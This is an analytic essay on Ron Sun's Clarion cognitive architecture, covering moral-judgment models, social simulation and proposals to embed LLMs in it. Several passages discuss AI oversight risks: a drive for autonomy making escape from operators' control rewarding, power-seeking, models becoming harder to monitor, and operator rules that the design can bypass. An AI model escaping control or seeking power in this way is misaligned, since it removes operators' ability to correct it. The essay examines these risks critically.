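The best-known conflict theory, by the psychologist Joshua Greene, began with two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five workers. In one, a bystander can flip a switch to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one worker. In the other, the bystander can stop it only by pushing a large man off a footbridge to his death. Both actions kill one person to save five, but Guglielmo (2015) explains in *Moral judgment as information processing* that most people accept flipping the switch and tend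 to reject the push. On Greene's account, judgments about rights and duties come mainly from intuitive emotional responses, and judgments about the greater good come from controlled reasoning. In his view, the thought of pushing someone triggers an emotional aversion that the thought of flipping a switch does not.

A motivational theory can explain the same difference without assigning one answer to emotion and the other to reason. Clarion's equations can illustrate this, again with example numbers that are not Bretz and Sun's. Nurturance has a strength of 0.6 in both dilemmas. Honour has a deficit of 0.8, and its stimulus is 0.3 for the switch but 0.9 for the footbridge, because pushing a man breaks a far stronger norm. Honour's strength is therefore 0.24 for the switch and 0.72 for the footbridge. Saving the five has a relevance of 0.7 to nurturance and none to honour, while refraining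 has a relevance of 0.2 to nurturance and 0.8 to honour.

| | Saving the five | Refraining | Stronger goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 0.42 | 0.31 | Flip the switch |
| Footbridge | 0.42 | 0.70 | Do not push |

Motives support both options here, and a person could reach either judgment intuitively or after careful thought. The theory also allows for people who disagree. For someone with an honour deficit of 0.3, refraining from pushing on the footbridge would have a strength of only 0.34, so that person would probably push.

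Sun's theory still includes emotion, but later in the sequence. In *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?*, he says emotion arises mainly from active drives and the actions open to the agent, with reasoning as a secondary influence. He therefore keeps the distinction between implicit and explicit processes but rejects the idea that each has its own kind of moral verdict.

The simulations in *Two Models of Moral Judgment* reproduced the human data that researchers had originally used to support the conflict theory, and covered a wider range of findings. Bretz and Sun conclude that the motivational account is more accurate. Even if they are wrong, the original data cannot establish a basic conflict between emotion and reason, because a model without one can produce the same data. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, which comes from outside Sun's group, also disputes,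 as its title suggests, the evidence for the view that moral judgments come from two independent, competing processes.

The wider coverage is harder to assess, because Vigo's warning about free parameters applies to a model with a dozen drives. In the trolley example, the footbridge verdict depends on setting the stimulus for honour to 0.9, a value that doesn't come from the equations. The strongest test would measure people's motives first and then predict who would push.

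Stan Franklin, whose IDA program is a rival model of consciousness, proposed a model of moral decisions in 2010 with the ethicists Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen. In it, a possible action enters the global workspace, where other processes can object to it or support it. Explicit moral rules and feelings from past experience can both play a part. Franklin and his colleagues focus on how considerations compete for attention, whereas Sun focuses on why some considerations weigh more with one person than with another.

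### Would human-like drives make AI safer?

Sun also claims that building human-like motives into AI would improve its alignment, meaning its fit with human intentions and values. In the 2024 paper he calls motives "central" to alignment and cites his work with Bretz. In a footnote to *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs* (2025), he repeats that such motivation "can enhance value alignment and mutual intelligibility with humans".

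Neither paper reports an experiment on this. The simulations with Bretz compared a model's judgments with people's, so they bear only on the claim about people. A relevant experiment would give an LLM the same difficult requests with and without a set of drives and check which version behaved better.

A system that cared about fairness and nurturance would have a reason to consider others in situations its designers had not foreseen. People might also find such a system easier to predict, since they have lifelong experience of these motives in one another.

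A correct description of human judgment does not show which judgments are right. Most people refuse to push the man off the footbridge, but reproducing that refusal in a model does not show that they are correct, and people with different drives would disagree anyway. Human motives can also produce behaviour that nobody would want an AI system to copy. Wilson and colleagues describe a Clarion simulation of an experiment on racial stereotyping, in which participants saw a black or a white face and then had to identify an object as a gun or a tool. Some of them expected to discuss their answers publicly. In the model, public exposure strengthens the honour drive. As this drive grows stronger, explicit control first increases and then decreases. Past the peak, a stronger wish to avoid blame therefore gives stereotyped associations more influence. This may be good psychology, but an AI system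 that copied it faithfully would be less fair under scrutiny.

Sun's list of drives also includes power and autonomy, and he names both among the motives an LLM would acquire from Clarion. An AI system with a strong autonomy drive would find it rewarding to escape its operators' control. The achievement drive can also lead to harm. In the 2025 paper, a Clarion agent fetches a knife for someone in an unfamiliar house and is rewarded because success satisfies drives such as achievement. Fetching the knife for an attacker would satisfy achievement just as well, so safety would depend on whether other drives were strong enough to oppose it.

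Sun's theory partly addresses the risk that an agent with a drive for power would seek too much of it. According to Wilson and colleagues, an agent tries to satisfy its drives moderately. It would therefore at some point have enough power, unlike a system that maximises a single quantity without limit. Deference and fairness would also counteract its desire for control. But the designers would still have to decide how much power is enough and how strongly deference should count, which is an ethical decision. Human psychology cannot settle it, because these settings vary widely among real people, and some are very dangerous.

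Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 for leaving such motives out. Their proposed "Scientist AI" would form theories to explain what it observes and answer questions about them, but have no goals of its own. Sun's best reply is that a system without motives would be aimless, or would depend on knowledge coded in advance or on outside feedback. He adds that it is unclear where such feedback would come from in the natural world.

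That is a good argument about a robot that has to manage alone, but it is weaker against Bengio's proposal, because the people who use a question-answering system supply its purposes. Even an autonomous agent needs only some source of goals, not necessarily the human one. Engineers could keep curiosity and nurturance and leave out the drive for power. The result would be a less realistic model of a person, which matters for Sun's psychology, but in his case for alignment he gives no reason to think the machine would be less safe.

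### From individual minds to societies

In a 2005 article with L. Andrew Coward and Michael Zenzen, Sun distinguished four levels at which researchers can explain behaviour: the physiology of the brain, the components of a mind, the whole person, and the social processes between people. He thinks explanations should connect these levels. A bank run, for example, is a social event, but its speed depends on how individual depositors perceive danger and how readily they copy one another. Sun therefore wants to ground social science in cognition. His method, which he calls cognitive social simulation, gives each member of an artificial society a cognitive architecture instead of a few simple rules.

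Sun and Naveh (2004) tried this in *Simulating Organizational Decision-Making Using a Cognitively Realistic Agent Model*, with a task from *Design Versus Cognition* (Carley, Prietula and Lin, 1998). An organisation has to classify aircraft, for instance as hostile, when each member sees only some of the information. In a team the members vote, while in a hierarchy they report to a superior who decides. Information access is either "blocked", so that several members see the same features, or "distributed", so that they see different ones. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions by people, Clarion and four earlier models. The last row is each model's average distance from the human scores, in percentage points.

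| | People | Clarion | Radar-Soar | CORP-P-ELM | CORP-ELM | CORP-SOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team, blocked | 50.0 | 53.2 | 73.3 | 78.3 | 88.3 | 81.7 |
| Team, distributed | 56.7 | 59.3 | 63.3 | 71.7 | 85.0 | 85.0 |
| Hierarchy, blocked | 46.7 | 45.0 | 63.3 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 81.7 |
| Hierarchy, distributed | 55.0 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 85.0 |
| Average gap | – | 3.3 | 12.1 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 31.3 |

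Clarion comes much closer to the human scores than any of the others. Like people, it does better with distributed information under both structures. However, the benefit of teams is 8 to 10 points in the model and only 2 to 3 among people. How closely the model matches people also depends on when training stops. Sun and Naveh took these scores from the last 1,000 of 4,000 training cycles, and also examined performance after 100 and 20,000 cycles.

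They then varied the agents' cognition. Performance depended strongly on the learning rate (F = 32.47), the readiness to generalise a rule (F = 15.91) and the probability of relying on the implicit level (F = 11.73). F compares the variation a setting causes with the background variation, and all three effects were significant at p < 0.001. Randomness in the agents' choices made no significant difference. After 4,000 cycles, the effect of readiness to generalise also depended on whether the agents worked in a team or a hierarchy (F = 5.93, p < 0.05). A manager could therefore draw the wrong conclusion from a simulation that compared structures with only one kind of agent.

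A second study, *A cognitively based simulation of academic science* (Naveh and Sun, 2006), had a different result. Naveh and Sun started from a model by the sociologist Nigel Gilbert, who had used equations to reproduce the growth of academic publishing. In academic publishing, a few authors write many papers and most write very few. Under the rule Alfred Lotka proposed in 1926, for every 100 authors with one paper, there are about 25 with two and 11 with three. Naveh and Sun replaced Gilbert's equations with Clarion agents and obtained results comparable to his and to the human data. Changing the agents' cognitive settings could change the total number of papers, but generally did not change how they were distributed among authors.

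This result counts against the strongest form of Sun's position. If simulated authors with quite different minds produce the same lopsided distribution, the explanation probably lies in how science is organised, and Gilbert's simpler model was adequate to explain it. However, total output and accuracy in the aircraft task did change with the agents' cognition. In a 2012 article with Fleischer, Sun later added motives to a simulation of tribal survival, and in 2018 he proposed cognitive social simulation as a tool for making policy. Varying the agents' minds is a useful check on policy forecasts, because a forecast that changes as a result can be no more reliable than the psychological assumptions behind it.

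## Does Sun think language models need a cognitive architecture?

Sun thinks LLMs need a cognitive architecture if they are to work like a whole human mind, or if people are to inspect and control them. He is less sure that they need one to reason well. In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun defends four propositions:

1. LLMs correspond to human intuition and instinct.
2. A full model of the mind also needs explicit, symbolic processes.
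3. A cognitive architecture with both kinds of process can supply what LLMs lack.
4. LLMs can in turn improve such architectures.

His case rests mostly on other researchers' experiments and on philosophy, because the combined system is still at an early stage.

### Why he compares language models to intuition

Sun uses "intuition" to mean understanding that comes without explicit reasoning, and "instinct" to mean a pattern of response that doesn't require such reasoning. In 1986 Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus argued in *Mind over Machine* that computers could not capture expert intuition. Sun thinks this was true of the symbolic programs of the time. LLMs are different because they pick up statistical patterns from an enormous amount of repeated experience. He thinks people acquire much of their intuition the same way.

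Some of Sun's evidence is that LLMs and people get similar scores on the same task. In a false-belief task, the participant has to predict what someone else wrongly believes. If Anna leaves her keys in a drawer and Tom moves them while she is out, the right answer is that Anna will look in the drawer. Sun reports that in a 2023 study by Trott and colleagues, an LLM answered correctly 74.5% of the time and people 82.7%. Similar scores are weak evidence that LLMs and people use the same process, since a participant could get the same score by intuition or by working out each answer.

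Shared errors are better evidence. Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) found that an LLM, like people, reasoned more accurately when the logically correct answer was also believable. For example, the argument "All flowers need water, and roses need water, so roses are flowers" is invalid, but tempting because its conclusion is true. Whether a conclusion is believable has no bearing on whether the argument is valid, so a reasoner who falls for this one is probably relying on association rather than logical rules. Han and colleagues (2023) found that an LLM also shared people's habits in generalising from examples, such as giving more weight to typical ones. But these experiments all used models from 2023 or earlier, so they cannot show whether current models make the same errors.

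### Can a model trained only on text know about the world?

Critics object that such a model has intuitions about words but not about the things they stand for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary alone. Every definition leads to more symbols, and nothing connects them to the world.

Sun's answer draws on the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière. An LLM is trained to predict the next piece of text, but doing that well may require it to capture facts about the world. People write about things they have seen and handled, so a causal chain runs from those things through the writers and their text to the model. On this view, the chain is enough for referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents. Cameras and robot arms would give a model more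 information, but it could refer to things without them.

He also cites Marjieh and colleagues (2023), who had a text-only LLM judge how similar colours were from their hex codes, the strings that specify colours on web pages. Its judgments correlated with people's at between 0.6 and 0.9. The model had evidently learned how colours relate to one another, but that does not settle whether its word "red" refers to red. A person blind from birth can talk about red and mean red, having learned the word from people who see it, which suggests that reference can pass from speaker to speaker. But a blind person also connects many other words to things through touch and hearing, which a text-only model cannot do.

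Sun acknowledges the opposing view in a footnote. Bender and Koller (2020) argue that meaning cannot emerge from statistical associations among linguistic forms alone, and Chemero (2023) argues that LLMs differ from human minds because they have no bodies. The first objection applies only partly to models that also process images and sound, but the second still applies fully.

The dispute matters for Clarion's own symbols, whose grounding Sun discussed in 2000 in *Symbol grounding: A new look at an old issue*. *Can A Cognitive Architecture Fundamentally Enhance LLMs?* explains that perceptual and motor modules connect Clarion's bottom level to the world, and that the top-level symbols are grounded through their links to the bottom level. If the critics are right that a text-only LLM isn't grounded, using one as the bottom level would leave the top-level symbols ungrounded too. Sun would keep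 the perceptual and motor modules connected to the LLM, which would give Clarion a connection to the world besides text.

### The Chinese room

Even a model that behaves intuitively might only be imitating intuition. John Searle made the best-known argument of this kind in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and using a rule book to answer messages in Chinese. The answers look fluent, but the person understands none of them. Searle concludes that something can behave as if it understands when it doesn't.

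Sun replies that no such room could work, because one person with a rule book would be far too slow to pass a conversational test and the task would be too complex. If billions of people each acted as one unit in a neural network, the group might pass, but Sun would then say that the group understands Chinese even though no member does. This is why he treats broadly intuitive behaviour as a sign of real intuition.

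The point about speed doesn't answer Searle, because a thought experiment can allow the person a thousand years per answer. The point about the group is better, but Searle had already answered a version of it by imagining that the person memorises all the rules and still understands nothing. Sun's thesis doesn't depend on refuting Searle. If intuition is the ability to reach good judgments without explicit steps, a system that reliably does so has intuition. Searle's argument is about understanding, which may require more.

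### Clarion with language models inside

The older Clarion's implicit level used small three-layer networks, which could not hold the vast amount of unspoken knowledge that people have and tended to lose old knowledge when they learned something new. Clarion also could not converse. In the *Roles of LLMs* paper, Sun proposes Clarion_L, which puts one LLM at the implicit level of the non-action-centered subsystem to supply intuition and another at the implicit level of the action-centered subsystem to supply instinct. In *Enhancing Computational Cognitive Architectures with LLMs*, Sun (2025) extends the idea to all four subsystems.

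| Subsystem | Explicit level | Implicit level |
|---|---|---|
| Action-centered | rules for action, and prompts to the LLM | an LLM that recommends actions |
| Non-action-centered | stated facts and a program that draws inferences from them | an LLM that reasons intuitively |
| Motivational | goals | drives, which a fine-tuned LLM can activate |
| Metacognitive | rules for when to retry or give up | an LLM that reflects on past attempts |

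The two levels communicate in ordinary language. The top level sends the LLM a prompt, then checks, corrects or uses the reply. Sun compares this to inner speech, in which the explicit mind questions an implicit mind whose workings it cannot see.

In Sun's main example, someone in an unfamiliar house asks a Clarion agent, "could you bring me a knife?" The action-centered subsystem searches its rules and finds nothing about this house. It also prompts its LLM, which has no information about the house either and suggests thinking the problem over. The request and the current situation then go into working memory, a small temporary store that the subsystems share.

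The non-action-centered subsystem reads them there. Its stated facts don't help, but its LLM encodes the fact that people usually keep knives in kitchens and outputs "try the kitchen of the house". The action-centered subsystem reads this suggestion from working memory and sends the agent to the kitchen. The agent repeats the process to decide where in the kitchen to look, until it finds a knife, delivers it and receives a reward from its satisfied drives.

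The reward trains the LLM that recommends actions, and Clarion extracts a rule from what that LLM has learned, such as "if someone wants a knife and the house is unfamiliar, go to the kitchen." Clarion then refines the rule much as the original version did, except that it narrows a rule only by undoing an earlier widening. When a whole attempt fails, the metacognitive LLM writes a comment on what went wrong, and the agent tries again with that comment in working memory.

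### How much of this has Sun tested?

The 2025 paper contains worked examples and a partial specification, but no measured results. The examples also don't separate Clarion's contribution from that of other methods. Sun credits the method of reasoning between actions to Yao and colleagues (2023) and the method of reflecting on failed attempts to Shinn and colleagues (2023), and both methods work without Clarion. An LLM agent with those two methods but no drives or extracted rules might find the knife just as quickly.

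The January 2024 paper reports one small trial, in which an unnamed LLM was asked how to plant four trees so that each is the same distance from every other. This is impossible on flat ground, but three trees can form a triangle with the fourth on a hill in the middle. The LLM failed even when the prompt said to assume three-dimensional space. When the prompt also said that the task had a simple solution and asked for it in under 30 words, the LLM correctly answered that the trees should form a tetrahedron.

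Sun says this "arguably shows the importance of symbolic processes in guiding LLMs". The evidence is a single comparison of two prompts, and LLMs can give different answers to the same prompt. The extra sentences came from a person who knew that a simple solution existed, and Clarion would have had to determine on its own that such a hint was appropriate.

In *Rule Extraction from Large Language Models within the Clarion Cognitive Architecture*, Killian and Sun (2025) start more systematic work on extracting rules. They put SBERT, a language model that turns sentences into numerical vectors, at Clarion's bottom level. Their method slides a window along a text and forms rules from short runs of words. They use it to predict personality from essays, where a rule might link a phrase such as "stayed in my room" to low extraversion. In their abstract, they describe the experiments as ongoing and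 report potential for better performance and easier explanation, but give no figures. SBERT does not write replies or plan actions, so even a good result would test only a small part of the 2025 design.

Outside Sun's group, Trinh and colleagues (2024) paired a language model with a symbolic deduction program to solve Olympiad geometry problems. Sun cites this as a case of synergy. Their result supports hybrid systems in general, but their system has no drives or metacognitive subsystem and is not evidence that Clarion's way of combining the parts is better.

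Two audits from 2026 show why anyone building the new Clarion should test each part separately. *Real Computation or Merely Naming?* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined an LLM agent system with 25 modules named after mental functions. For 18 of them, the computed value never reached the system's output. The "global workspace" gave 200 different contents the same consciousness score. Some faults were only in the connections. After repairs, a planning module went from solving 2.8% of its test tasks to solving all of them.

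*The Testability Gap* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) then surveyed 59 popular software projects that advertise a cognitive architecture. In 42% of them, the documentation referred to missing code files, most of which had never existed. Five older architectures, including Soar and ACT-R, had no such references.

Neither study covered Clarion, so neither is evidence against it. Sun and Naveh's simulations also partially defend the original Clarion, because changing how the agents learned changed how well the organisation performed. Such tests matter more once Clarion contains an LLM, because a strong LLM may complete a task alone even if the drives or rules around it contribute nothing. Sun's group could check this by switching off one component at a time and measuring what the agent can no longer do.

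### Do language models still lack explicit reasoning?

Sun's *Roles of LLMs* paper cites clear failures by the LLMs of its time. In one study, they often just chose the answer that shared the most words with the question. Sun added that educated people can overcome such biases, as they do when proving mathematical theorems.

LLMs can now prove hard theorems. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026) dates the proof to October 18 and a version in Lean, a program that checks every step, to the next day. Lean is a symbolic system, so Sun could fairly call the combination a hybrid. But Lean confirmed reasoning that the models had already done.

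Progress on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments, has also been fast. The best models scored under 1% when the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). The 30-point difference shows that the setup around a model still matters, but it doesn't show that the setup has to consist of symbols and rules.

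These results are consistent with Sun's forecast. He wrote that larger models might eventually master symbolic reasoning, and recalled that Hubert Dreyfus had wrongly predicted that computers would never beat the best chess players. But the results do make his description of what LLMs lack outdated. His second proposition still holds as a claim about people, who reason explicitly regardless of what machines can do. It is now much weaker as engineering advice, since a system can evidently produce rigorous proofs without a separate symbolic level like Clarion's.

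Sun gave a different reply in 2025, when models trained to reason were already doing well in mathematics. He argues that training can improve human intuition too. A practised logician may reason correctly without going through the steps, and a chess master may see a good move before analysing it. Good reasoning therefore does not show that a system has anything beyond intuition. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which fits this view.

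Under this reply, poor reasoning shows that LLMs are intuitive and good reasoning shows that their intuition is well trained, so no test score can count against the thesis. Sun would need to say what other evidence could. He used the believability effect to support the thesis, so its absence might count against it. If a new model judged unbelievable arguments as accurately as believable ones, even on unfamiliar subjects, it would have lost a main point of resemblance to intuition. Researchers might also find a mechanism inside an LLM that applies the same rule to any content, as Clarion's top level does. That would be an explicit process inside the network, where Sun says there is none.

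### Keeping the symbols outside

Sun has another argument that does not depend on how well LLMs reason. Even if they mastered all symbolic processing, he would not train all of it into them, because people want to be able to understand, track, control and explain what a system does. With a separate set of symbols and rules, people could read a rule, see when the system used it and change it without retraining a network. Models that solve hard problems without showing their steps make this argument stronger.

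The 2025 design provides less of this control than the argument implies. The action-centered subsystem chooses at random between its explicit rules and its LLM, with odds that depend on how well each has done. If an operator added the rule "never hand a knife to someone who is making threats," Clarion would sometimes follow the LLM's recommendation instead, and the rule would have no effect. Sun mentions that the explicit mind can veto implicitly started actions, but the specification gives the top level no general veto. LLMs may also activate the drives, set the goals and estimate the reward, so much of what determines the agent's behaviour would remain as hard to interpret as before.

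Sun suggests that the extracted rules could explain the agent's actions, and that Clarion could obtain them by prompting the LLM. But an LLM can generate a sensible rule that played no part in its choice, so operators would have to test each rule by changing the situation it describes and checking whether the agent's behaviour changes as the rule predicts.

Sun could fix the first problem by giving some rules absolute priority. Even then, he would have shown only that an LLM should work under a readable and enforceable layer of control, which ordinary software can provide without drives or a model of human memory.

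Sun also argues that a human-like system needs abilities he thinks LLMs cannot provide, such as monitoring its own thinking and learning permanently from one example. Clarion has an advantage in learning from one example, because its top level can store a new rule at once and keep it. This is a reason to add lasting memory to LLMs, but that memory need not be symbolic.

### Full human–machine symbiosis

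Sun wants machines to resemble people so that the two can achieve full symbiosis, a goal that predates his work on LLMs. By full symbiosis, he means a partnership in which people and autonomous machines understand and trust each other as teammates do. In 1960 J. C. R. Licklider predicted a close partnership between people and computers, and estimated that by 1980 machines might do much thinking on their own. Sun (2020), in *Potential of full human–machine symbiosis through truly intelligent cognitive systems*, calls this too optimistic and too narrow, because Licklider considered only technical ability. By a "truly intelligent" system, Sun means one with human-like motivation, emotion and personality as well as human-like reasoning.

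Sun's argument is mainly about trust. He says people evolved to trust others whose motives resemble their own, because they can understand those motives and so predict their behaviour. Relying on a robot vacuum cleaner is not trust in this sense. A machine that recognised a colleague's frustration could look for a way to help, and the colleague could in turn make sense of the machine's behaviour. Some critics say people could never fully trust a machine that had not lived through something like the loss of a parent. Sun answers that many young people have not lost a parent either, and others trust them anyway.

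Shared motives make behaviour easier to understand, but not necessarily more trustworthy. People understand a swindler's greed, for example, and still should not lend the swindler money. Sun also wants truly intelligent machines to serve as instruments for monitoring and regulating people's behaviour and emotions. People might well trust a machine partner less if it monitored and regulated them.

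Sun considers the danger that an independent machine's motives might conflict with people's interests. He replies that humans have stayed largely cooperative in the long run, so there is reason to hope that machines very like them could cooperate too, though he says we can only find out from experience. But by his own account, human cooperation depends on social ties and mutual need as well as on motives. People need one another for food, care and company. A machine with human-like motives that did not need people would lack one of the main reasons humans have for cooperating.
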